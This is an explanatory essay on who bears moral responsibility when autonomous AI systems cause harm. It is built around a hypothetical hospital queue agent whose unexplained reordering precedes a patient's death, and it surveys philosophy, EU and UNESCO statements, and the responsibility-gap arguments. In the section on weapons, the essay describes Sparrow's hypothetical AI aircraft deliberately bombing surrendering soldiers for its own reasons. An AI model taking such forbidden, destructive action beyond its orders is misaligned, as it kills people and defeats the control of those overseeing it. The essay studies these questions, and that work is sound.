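# Who bears moral responsibility when autonomous AI systems act beyond human control, explanation or comprehension

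## What does it take to be morally responsible for something?

Moral responsibility for autonomous AI systems concerns who, if anyone, deserves blame when a machine that chooses its own actions harms someone, and no person chose, foresaw or can explain what it did. The candidates include the companies that build such systems, the organisations and people who use or oversee them, and, on some views, the systems themselves. Philosophers developed most of the relevant concepts for people, in arguments about drunk drivers, forgetful parents and hypnosis, and largely reuse them in the debate about machines.

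### A death in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to manage its queue for beds. An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, usually with a language model at its core. The agent reads patients' records and test results day and night and reorders the queue, and hospital rules require a nurse to approve every change. One night the agent moves a man with stomach pain from third place to eleventh. The change appears on the nurse's screen among hundreds of others, and she approves it after looking at it for a few seconds. Hours later, the man dies in a corridor from a bleed that ward staff would probably have caught. An inquiry finds the record of the change, but nobody at the hospital or the company that made the agent can explain why the agent moved him.

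The company is the agent's developer. The hospital, which put the agent to work, is its deployer, and the nurse, whose job is to watch what it does, is its supervisor. Then there is the agent itself. Other settings also have a separate user, who gives the system a particular task.

### What "responsible" can mean

If the man's family ask who is responsible, they may get several answers that use the word in different senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the main senses, and writers on AI still start from his list, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues do in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, used a similar list in 2018.

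In the thinnest sense, being responsible for something means causing it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this with a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose to kill her colleagues, she would also be to blame for their deaths.

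Many things count as causes of any given outcome. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. By that test, the nurse's click, the agent's reordering, the hospital's decision to buy the agent and the developer's decision to sell it all helped to cause the delay. A machine, or even a fly, can be a cause as easily as a person can.

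Blameworthiness requires more. A person is blameworthy when it is fitting to blame her because she did wrong and has no excuse. Much modern thinking about blameworthiness goes back to P.F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* explains, that resentment responds to the quality of other people's will towards us, which is why an accidental injury angers us less than the same injury from someone who despises us. Someone who shows that the injury was an accident has an excuse, though others may still blame her on other occasions. A small child has an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand better of it. In the hospital case, if the nurse or an engineer is blameless, it is because she has an excuse, whereas people who think it absurd to blame the agent usually have an exemption in mind.

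Accountability, in the everyday sense, is the duty to explain and justify what happened to those entitled to ask. The hospital's director may owe the family an account even if she did nothing wrong. (Philosophers often use the same word to mean being open to moral sanction, which is much closer to blameworthiness, and Porter and colleagues follow them.) Liability is the duty to compensate for damage, and it too can exist without blame. For example, an employer often has to pay when its delivery driver hits a parked car, even if the employer is not at fault.

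"Responsibilities" can also mean the duties of a role. A teacher has to keep the classroom safe, and the nurse has to check the agent's changes. Porter and colleagues propose tests for whether such a duty is reasonable to assign. It should be clearly worded and suit the setting, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with her other duties. For example, they call it unrealistic to require a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantaneously. A duty to check hundreds of changes in a night may also be unrealistic.

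Most of the philosophical difficulty concerns blameworthiness. Philosophers usually name two conditions for it. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) counts four conditions because it lists separately two that others take for granted, that the candidate is the right kind of agent and that it played some causal part.

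### Control

The everyday excuse "I couldn't help it" appeals to a lack of control. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, imagine Kevin, whose kleptomania gives him an irresistible desire to steal. If Kevin really cannot resist, it seems wrong to blame him for stealing.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample to the view that control means having been able to do otherwise. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can interfere with Jones's thinking to make sure he does it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems responsible, since he acted entirely for his own reasons. Critics object that Black could be certain of Jones's choice in advance only if something already determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible.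 The example is still influential because it draws attention to what actually led Jones to act.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the best-known theory of control on this idea in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which a person has when the process that actually produces her action is her own and responds to reasons. A man under hypnosis lacks it, since he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Jones has it because his ordinary deliberation would have responded to a good reason to stop, and Black, who would have overridden that deliberation, played no part in what happened.

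Moral responsibility does not require perfect responsiveness to reasons. A driver slightly over the speed limit on an empty road ignores the signs, but he would brake for a child at the kerb. Fischer and Ravizza require only what they call moderate responsiveness to reasons. The driver's dispositions must form an understandable pattern, so if one child is reason enough for him to brake, two children must be as well. The reasons he recognises must also include moral ones. Fischer and Tognazzini see no problem in supposing that an unreflective habit is a person's own and responds to reasons.

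The nurse was acting from habit by the end of her shift. On this view, she still had some control over the man's place in the queue if a strange-looking change would have made her stop. If she would have pressed "approve" whatever the screen showed, she had little control, even though nobody forced her to press it.

Some philosophers, known as attributionists, reject the control condition. They hold that people are open to blame for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters, including some lapses they did not control. Critics reply that this reduces blame to little more than a low opinion of someone. The debate about machines still usually starts from the control condition.

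Nobody in the hospital intended the man's death, so anyone responsible for it must be responsible because of something else they did. According to Carolina Sartorio, someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided she meets the requirements about knowledge. Failures to act can count too, such as not testing the agent on patients with stomach pain. Whether anyone is responsible for the death then depends on whether they meet those requirements about knowledge.

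### Knowledge, and ignorance that does not excuse

A common excuse is "I didn't know". In Fischer and Tognazzini's example, nobody has told Dan that Kevin's birthday party is a surprise, so he chats to Kevin about it. Dan ruins the surprise but is not to blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to examine what a person must know to be blameworthy. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John must apparently be aware of what he is doing (he may think the button is a light switch), what makes it wrong, what it may lead to, and that he could do something else instead. Philosophers dispute the details of each requirement, and Sartorio rejects the last one.

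A true belief seems to be enough to meet the knowledge requirement for moral responsibility. Gideon Rosen describes a man who poisons his wife with arsenic that he bought from a notorious liar. Given the seller's record, the man had no business believing that it was arsenic, so he did not strictly know it. But his belief was true, and he is as guilty as if he had known. The nurse had a true belief about her action under one description, since she knew that she was approving a change to a queue, but she did not know that the change would send a bleeding man to the back of it.

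Ignorance does not always excuse, because it can be the person's own fault. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign that warned about the button. Holly Smith called these "benighting acts", meaning acts or omissions by which someone keeps herself ignorant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who starts her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, a device that holds a parked aircraft's controls still, is engaged. She is to blame for the take-off if her ignorance of the lock is her own fault.

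Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy have all argued that a person is to blame for a benighting act, the earlier act that left her ignorant, only if she knew that it was wrong. If she did not know, she is to blame for that further ignorance only if it came from a still earlier benighting act, and the same condition applies to that act. She is therefore to blame only if the chain leads back to a moment when she did something while consciously believing that she should not. Such moments are rare, and Rosen adds that they are very hard to identify from outside. It follows that most people who do harm in ignorance are not to blame, or at least that others are seldom in a position to blame them.

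Most philosophers think this argument goes wrong, but they disagree about where. Alexander Guerrero argues that uncertainty can be enough for responsibility, because a person who suspects that an act may be wrong already has a reason to hold back. William FitzPatrick points to vices such as arrogance, laziness and lack of curiosity. His example is Mr. Potter, a businessman who sees nothing wrong with his ruthless methods, but could have learned better if he had been less dismissive of criticism. Levy replies that Potter does not see his dismissiveness as a vice. Potter therefore has no reason, from his own point of view, to change, and Levy concludes that it is not reasonable to expect him to.

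The boldest reply is that a person can be to blame without any awareness, as long as she should and could have known. George Sher supports it with the story of Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. The errand normally takes minutes, but a dispute at the school takes hours, and she forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. Many people blame her, even though she bears the dog no ill will and had no reason to expect a delay. Levy suspects that the bad result distorts their judgment. In 2019, however, Samuel Murray and colleagues reported evidence that such judgments depend mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

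A finding about what people think does not show that they are right. But Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy ask us to accept a lot, namely that much of ordinary blame is a mistake, and the "should and could have known" standard seems to better describe how people hold one another responsible. With AI systems, it is often harder to establish that someone could have known than that she should have. Whether she could have known depends on what evidence she had and whether she had a real chance to take it in, which the nurse had a few seconds to do.

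### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Dan, who spoiled the surprise, goes to Kevin's party after all. He gets drunk, drives home, and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are so poor. Even if by then he no longer had the control that responsibility requires, almost everyone would still hold him responsible. The tracing argument explains why his responsibility for the accident goes back to his decision to drink, when he did have control. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who thought that a careless man can be responsible for his carelessness if it grew out of his earlier choices.

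An earlier choice is not enough. Dan must also have been able to foresee, when he was drinking, that it might end in an accident, and he could, because everybody knows that alcohol can have this effect. *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (Tiffany, 2025) discusses a contrasting case. Cindy Talock drank three cups of vodka punch over four hours at a party, without knowing that someone had added a date-rape drug. She then tried to drive home in a state close to that of an automaton. She had chosen to drink, but she could not have foreseen what the punch would do to her.

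The need for foresight causes a difficulty that Vargas made prominent in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). In many cases that seem to call for tracing, the agent fails the knowledge condition at the earlier time too. One of his examples is Jeff, who at fifteen turns himself into a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off a group of employees with great cruelty. Suppose he can no longer behave differently. He seems blameworthy, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs.

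Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he did not have to. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day in that manner, and probably not that he would ever fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly because of his character, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough.

Whether anyone is responsible for harm a machine causes depends a great deal on how specifically they must have been able to foresee it. No one could have foreseen that the hospital's agent would move this man down the list on this night, but almost anyone could have foreseen that an agent of its kind would eventually rank some patient too low. Fischer and Tognazzini's answer is persuasive in Jeff's case, but it needs a limit, because people can foresee that "something may go wrong" in nearly everything they do, including running a hospital without AI.

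Tiffany denies that blame transfers from the earlier act to the later one. Canadian criminal law once let the intention to get drunk substitute for the intention to commit a later assault, even if the effect of the drink or drug was unforeseeable. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck down the rule in May 2022, and Parliament replaced it with one that requires foreseeable risk. Tiffany thinks even the new rule is wrong in principle, because a guilty state of mind has to exist at the time of the wrong. On Tiffany's account, the wrong is becoming dangerously drunk, and the later injury is a harm it caused.

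Both accounts can hold Dan answerable for hitting the pedestrian, but Tiffany's fits machines more easily. Dan's case involves two human acts, the drinking and the driving, and one can argue about whether blame passes between them. The agent's reordering of the queue is not an act of the developer or the hospital, so if either is to blame for the death, it must be because of what people there did earlier and what that led to.

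### How an autonomous machine escapes people

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses how to act, and sometimes its own subgoals, without step-by-step human direction. Examples in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* range from Sony's robot dog AIBO, which learned to respond to its owner's phrases, to the Kargu-2, a drone that may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. "Autonomous" is an engineering term here and does not imply moral autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by principles one understands and accepts.

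Porter divides machine autonomy into independence from direct human intervention, from continuous human oversight and from explicit human instruction. A system can have much of one and little of another. The hospital's agent had little independence from intervention, at least officially, since every change needed a click, but it had a lot of independence from instruction, because nobody wrote a rule about when a man with stomach pain should drop eight places. Porter and colleagues call such systems under-specified because machine learning allows them to reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than that of ordinary software.

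People can lose their hold on such a system in different ways, and the differences matter for blame.

Loss of control means that no one can stop or steer the system in time. Porter gives the example of Jacinta, whose self-driving car detects a child late because of striped shadows on the road. The car alerts her to take over but leaves her less time than she needs. Jacinta may clearly see what is about to happen, so only the control condition is in question.

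Loss of explanation means that no one can say why the system did what it did. In another of Porter's examples, a robot in a care home helps an elderly man called Tom to stand up. One day Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot, for no reason that anyone can discern, wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The lack of an explanation most directly undermines accountability, because the people who owe Tom an account have none to give. It also obstructs tracing, since nobody can tell which earlier choice produced the fault. It affects the knowledge condition less directly, because that condition concerns what people could have foreseen before the event, not what they can explain afterwards. People can foresee a fault without being able to explain it. Many drivers, for example, know that their old car stalls in the rain but don't know why.

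Loss of comprehension goes further, because no one can understand what the system is doing even when shown. Suppose the developer gives the inquiry a complete record of the calculations behind the change to the queue. The record consists of billions of multiplications, and no human reader can work out a reason from them. Or suppose a later agent coordinates beds, ambulances and operating theatres by a plan too intricate for any doctor to follow, however patiently someone explains it. Loss of comprehension weakens the knowledge condition most, because people who approve such a plan do not know what they are approving under any description that matters. It also weakens control, because a supervisor who cannot tell a good plan from a disastrous one has no reason to press a working stop button at one moment rather than another. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, her supervision is not responsive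 to reasons she cannot grasp.

Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, but everyone involved lacks the control or knowledge that blame requires. The hospital case is less clear-cut. The nurse could have stopped the agent by pressing "reject", if having a few seconds to do so counts as being able to. No explanation was available, so it is unknown whether anyone could have understood one.

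## What did the European Group on Ethics ask about responsibility, and what did it answer?

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies issued on 9 March 2018, refers to the first death in a crash of a car that was driving itself, in 2016, and to diplomats' arguments in Geneva around the same time about weapons that choose their own targets.

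Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, set up the EGE in 1991. It reports to the president and the commissioners, and it now has 11 members from the sciences, the humanities, philosophy, ethics and law, according to EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition* (2026). In 2018 it had 15 members, and Christiane Woopen chaired it. The Statement's only rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, according to the university's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Statement is not an official Commission position, and the Commission did not have to agree with it.

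The EGE thought companies, professional bodies and governments were producing a patchwork of rules and codes. It feared developers would move wherever ethical standards were lowest, which it called "ethics shopping". It therefore asked the Commission to start work on a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, and offered nine principles as a first step.

It also sorted the moral questions into five categories: safety and the prevention of harm; human moral responsibility; governance, including regulation, testing and certification; democratic decision-making; and explainability and transparency. The responsibility category contains four questions.

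### Four questions about responsibility

The EGE asked where "morally relevant agency" lies in complex systems of people and machines. In the hospital case, one could look for it in the nurse, the managers who made her approve every change, the engineers, the AI agent, or the hospital as a whole. Investigators who looked only at the nurse would probably never ask why the screen showed her hundreds of changes a night.

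The group also asked how to attribute and apportion responsibility for bad outcomes, and who is responsible "in what sense". Its senses were much the same as Hart's, from causality to the duties of a role, so several people can be responsible for the man's death in different ways. Responsibility is easier to apportion in some of these senses than in others. A court can order the developer to pay 70% of the damages and the hospital 30%. But it is much less clear what it would mean for an engineer to deserve 70% of the blame, since two people who plan a murder together do not each deserve half of a murderer's blame.

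The European Group on Ethics (EGE) asked whether it makes sense to speak of "shared control" and "shared responsibility" between humans and smart machines. The question was practical because the EGE believed that teams of AI systems and professionals already did better in some fields than either could alone. It is easy to picture a driver and a car sharing control, with the driver steering and the car braking, but harder to picture them sharing responsibility. If responsibility follows control, then when a machine takes half of the control, either it also takes half of the responsibility or nobody holds that half.

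The EGE's remaining question was whether the people who still work alongside the machines would be moral "crumple zones", inserted just to absorb liability when something fails, or would be well placed to take responsibility for what they do. The answer depends a lot on how organisations design jobs. The nurse could reasonably answer for her approvals if she had thirty changes to review each night, with a reason attached to each. If she had hundreds and only a few seconds for each, she would mainly serve as someone for the inquiry to blame.

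### The answers

The EGE answered its questions mainly through a short argument that starts from the word "autonomy", rather than one by one. It associated moral autonomy with self-awareness and with acting on one's own reasons and values. It held that only human beings have autonomy in this sense, so it put the word in quotation marks when writing about machines. In its view, a system cannot have the moral standing of a person, however independently it operates. The EGE considered the ability and willingness to take responsibility part of being a person, and concluded that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot be "allocated or shifted" to technology.

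Taken literally, this goes too far, because causality is one of the senses the EGE lists, and a machine can certainly be a cause. The EGE probably meant that a machine's part in a harm does not relieve people of their responsibility, but sometimes it does. If a driver's well-maintained brakes fail without warning, she has an excuse that removes her responsibility without transferring it to the brakes.

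The argument also relies on a definition. The EGE did not try to show that no machine could ever have self-awareness or values of its own, and people who think one might will not accept its conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it only rules out the machine as the responsible party. It does not show that anyone else is responsible, unless we assume that somebody has to be.

The EGE reported that the debates about weapons and self-driving vehicles had reached a broad consensus that "meaningful human control" is essential for moral responsibility. The phrase came from proposals to limit future weapons, and the EGE took it to mean that humans, rather than computers, "should ultimately remain in control, and thus be morally responsible". It did not explain what makes control meaningful, but listed the question among the matters that now needed attention.

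Three of the nine principles are relevant to the question. The principle of autonomy protects people's freedom to set their own standards. According to the EGE, this freedom implies human responsibility, and therefore control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them. People should be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a machine. Systems should also be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or shut them down when they thought it morally necessary. These requirements resemble the control and knowledge conditions that philosophers set for blameworthiness.

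The principle of responsibility requires developers and users to direct autonomous systems towards the social and environmental good, as democratic deliberation defines it, and to take precautions against misuse. A developer can be responsible in this sense, as a careful parent is, before anything has gone wrong, but the principle does not help to decide who is to blame afterwards.

The EGE comes closer to an answer in its principle of rule of law and accountability, where it calls for "a fair and clear allocation of responsibilities". It leaves the question to lawmakers, urging governments and international organisations to clarify who is liable for the damage that autonomous systems cause.

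### When people are not in control

Suppose a swimming pool's rules require a lifeguard to watch the water at all times and thus be responsible for the swimmers. One afternoon a child drowns while nobody is watching. We can tell from the rule that something went wrong, but not whose fault it was. The lifeguard may have left early, the manager may have forgotten to fill in the rota, or the owner may have refused to pay for enough staff. Or the lifeguard may have had a heart attack a minute earlier, in which case perhaps nobody is to blame.

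The EGE's sentence about control has the same form. "Humans should remain in control, and thus be responsible" states a demand. People who meet the demand are responsible, but the sentence doesn't settle who is responsible, if anyone, when people fail to meet it.

The EGE wrote that the actions of learning systems are "often no longer intelligible" to people or open to their scrutiny. It said this was partly because nobody can establish how such systems reach their results beyond the initial algorithms, and partly because the data they learned from may no longer be available. Its example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Go in a way that, according to the EGE, nobody can fully understand. It added that many systems operate in the world unsupervised and may do things that their designers and owners did not foresee.

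If these claims are right that responsibility requires control and knowledge, that people often lack the knowledge, and that responsibility can never pass to the machine, then often nobody is responsible. The EGE did not draw this conclusion, and its principles are plainly meant to prevent that outcome.

A defender could reply that the EGE was describing a bad situation and demanding change, either by making systems understandable or by not using them for decisions about human beings. The text supports this reading, since the EGE held that it is wrong to manage people as we manage objects or data, even where the technology allows it. On this view, the hospital should not have let an AI agent order its queue unless staff could really intervene, and the people who allowed it did wrong.

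In other words, the blame would trace back to the decision to delegate. That is a substantial answer, but it needs a tracing argument that the EGE did not set out. Someone would still have to show who made the decision and how much of the danger they could have foreseen. The answer also works best for systems that nobody should have deployed. If the hospital had tested its agent thoroughly and given the nurse enough time and clear reasons, and the agent still did something no one could have anticipated, the demand for control would give no guidance about blame.

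It would be unfair to expect a twenty-page statement to settle these questions, and the EGE itself asked for more systematic research on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls the Statement a "promising outline" of a young field that had no authoritative overview. But later bodies often repeated the demand for control without settling what follows when people fail to meet it.

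### From the Statement to later rules

The EGE's work most clearly influenced the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines build "in particular" on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, according to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They are not binding, but set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Accountability includes ensuring that auditors can examine a system and that people it treats unjustly can get redress.

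The Commission also endorsed the rule that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. This improves on the Statement because it sets out people's duties when they cannot supervise a system closely. If the hospital knew that its nurse could give each change only a few seconds, it had a stronger duty to test the agent beforehand. An inquiry could then examine whether it did, even if nobody can explain the change that preceded the man's death.

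In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for binding law. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) records that members voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution calling for "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" technology. The legal affairs committee's proposed text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), cites the 2019 guidelines among its starting points but not the Statement, so the EGE's influence here was probably indirect.

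The committee wanted people to be able to regain control of high-risk systems when necessary. It also wanted the law to hold developers, deployers and users responsible for injury and harm under the relevant liability rules. Unlike the EGE, it therefore named who could be held responsible, though only for liability. It had the same difficulty as the EGE with explanation. It treated explainability, auditability and traceability as preconditions of accountability, while admitting that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result. If all three are necessary, accountability will sometimes be impossible. The more workable reading is that good records and outside inspection can partly make up for a missing explanation.

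UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went furthest in its 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI. It asked member states to ensure that it is "always possible" to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to physical persons or existing legal entities. It also opposed giving AI systems legal personality. This closely resembles the EGE's position, but many organisations held similar views by 2021, and the resemblance alone does not prove that the EGE influenced UNESCO.

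UNESCO's mention of legal entities covers hospitals and companies, so an inquiry following its approach can hold the hospital responsible even if it finds no individual at fault. UNESCO also traced responsibility back to the people who choose to rely on an AI system, which the EGE had only hinted at. They may do so for the sake of efficacy, but the decision to cede control remains theirs. It added that, as a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions. That rule is hard to apply here, because ordering a queue for beds seems like clerical work on most nights, and the hospital may not have recognised it as a life-and-death decision until the man died.

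The word "always" is also easier to justify for liability than for blame. A state can guarantee that someone is liable for every harm by passing a law that names who must pay. Whether anyone is blameworthy depends on what people actually controlled and knew, so a law cannot guarantee it. Governments can make blameless disasters rarer by requiring tests, records and proper supervision, but they cannot eliminate them by law.

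### The question since 2021

The EGE's more recent work on digital technology has mostly covered other subjects. In June 2023 it published an opinion on democracy in the digital age at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, according to the University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (2023). In September 2026 it issued a statement on combining AI with data from the human brain. The recommendations listed in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) concern data protection, individual rights and public oversight, and none addresses who is morally responsible for what a system does.

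National ethics bodies have come closer to the EGE's earlier question about responsibility. In May 2026, Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics published a joint opinion, *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare*. One of its five rapporteurs, Maria do Céu Patrão Neves, is listed as a vice-chair in the EGE's membership for 2022 to 2025.

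The three bodies insist that AI in healthcare must not create a responsibility gap, and they are more specific than the EGE about how to prevent one. They warn that medical staff tend to rely too much on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it, which can reduce human oversight to a formality. If a certified, highly accurate system gives a doctor a diagnosis without reasons, she has a strong incentive to agree, because she may be liable if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. If the system gives reasons she can assess, it is fair to hold her responsible for missing an error, as it would be if a colleague had made it. They think human responsibility stays "substantive" only if staff have training, procedural safeguards, an institution that knows the risks, and enough information to challenge the system's reasoning.

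By that standard, the nurse's click does not show that she had substantive responsibility for the man's place in the queue. The three bodies would make the hospital liable by default and let it recover money from an individual only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The man's family could then get compensation without proving the nurse was at fault, but they might still want to know whether anyone at the hospital deserves blame.

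## Why might no one be responsible for what an autonomous system does?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias concluded that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, and his title gave the debate its name. The European Group on Ethics later stopped short of that conclusion.

### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias starts with how people usually divide responsibility for machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that of a candle. Complicated machines come with a manual. Once the operator has learned from it what the machine will do, she can control the machine and takes over responsibility for it as long as it works as described.

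Learning machines make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that keeps adapting to traffic. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, not a manufacturing defect. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone in the building told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory.

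The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things these machines do.
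4. Society can avoid such cases only by giving up learning machines.
5. Giving them up is not a realistic option, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.
6. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap, which the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

Matthias argues that society must either give up learning machines or accept the responsibility gap, and he thinks it has in effect already chosen to accept the gap. He believes most citizens would not agree to do without planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. He asks for changes in moral practice and law to deal with the gap, but does not say what they should be.

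Most of his paper defends the claim about lost control. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes every line, and anyone can check it. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large mass of numbers, and people can find out what that is only by testing the network. If it keeps learning after the tests, the results soon go out of date. A software agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so she learns of a fault only much later.

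Having a person check the machine's decisions is an obvious remedy, but it can defeat the purpose of using the machine. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were always there to check it. The nurse in the hospital case is in a similar position, because a hospital with enough clinicians to judge each change to the queue carefully would have much less use for an AI agent.

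The rest of the argument applies less clearly to the hospital case. If the agent kept adjusting itself to what happened on the ward, it was like the lift. But if the developer fixed its settings before selling it, the agent that moved the man was the same one the developer had tested, and the developer can't say that it changed after the sale. It could still meet patients unlike any in the tests, and nobody could tell from its numbers why it acted as it did.

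Matthias also doesn't adequately support his inference from "nobody could have predicted this" to "nobody is responsible for it". He admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point, while his critics think it is the main one.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for responsibility in turn. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and its orders were clear. The AI acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

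The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns and decides for itself can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

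Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely hard to predict, but he thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. Punishing her might mean punishing her for something she could not control.

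Sparrow argues that the last candidate, the machine itself, cannot be responsible because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He also holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons at all. Matthias, by contrast, thought society could not give up its learning machines.

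In the hospital, the developer's engineers take the programmers' place and the managers take the commander's. If the engineers tested the agent carefully and warned the hospital about its limits, Sparrow's reasoning excuses them, but it is less clear that it excuses the managers. Sparrow's aircraft knew that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them for a reason, whereas nobody knows whether the hospital's agent had anything like a reason. If the agent was merely hard to predict, then by Sparrow's account it was like artillery, and the managers are responsible for the risk they took. His premise about war also does not carry over to medicine, where surgeons perform operations that kill a known share of patients and often nobody is at fault.

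Sparrow's remarks about human approval fit the nurse better. He expected armies to promise that a person would approve every attack, then abandon the promise because weapons that wait for a human lose to fully autonomous ones. Even a person with the final say may depend on a machine for what she knows, as the nurse depended on her screen. A fighter pilot may see icons for friend and foe that a computer has worked out from radar data. If an icon is wrong, it is doubtful that the decision to fire is fully hers.

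Sparrow's argument by elimination depends on his list of candidates being complete. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes dividing responsibility along the military chain of command. Sparrow considers each candidate separately, so he does not rule out that several people together bear a responsibility that none of them bears alone. But sharing responsibility among many people raises its own problems, which predate AI.

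### The problem of many hands

On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checks and management. Yet *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) recounts that the courts failed to identify anyone seriously enough at fault to receive a fitting penalty.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the idea fits computing because people and technical components share tasks and affect one another, and the more complex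 the whole is, the harder it is to say afterwards who was responsible.

A group can even do something that every member opposed. Da Silva discusses such a case about a pay cut, and a similar one could arise at the hospital. Suppose three managers agree to buy the agent only if it is accurate, it is affordable and nurses can supervise it, and they settle each question by majority vote. Each manager votes no on a different question, so each thinks the hospital should not buy the agent. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the hospital buys it. Each manager can show from her votes that she opposed the purchase.

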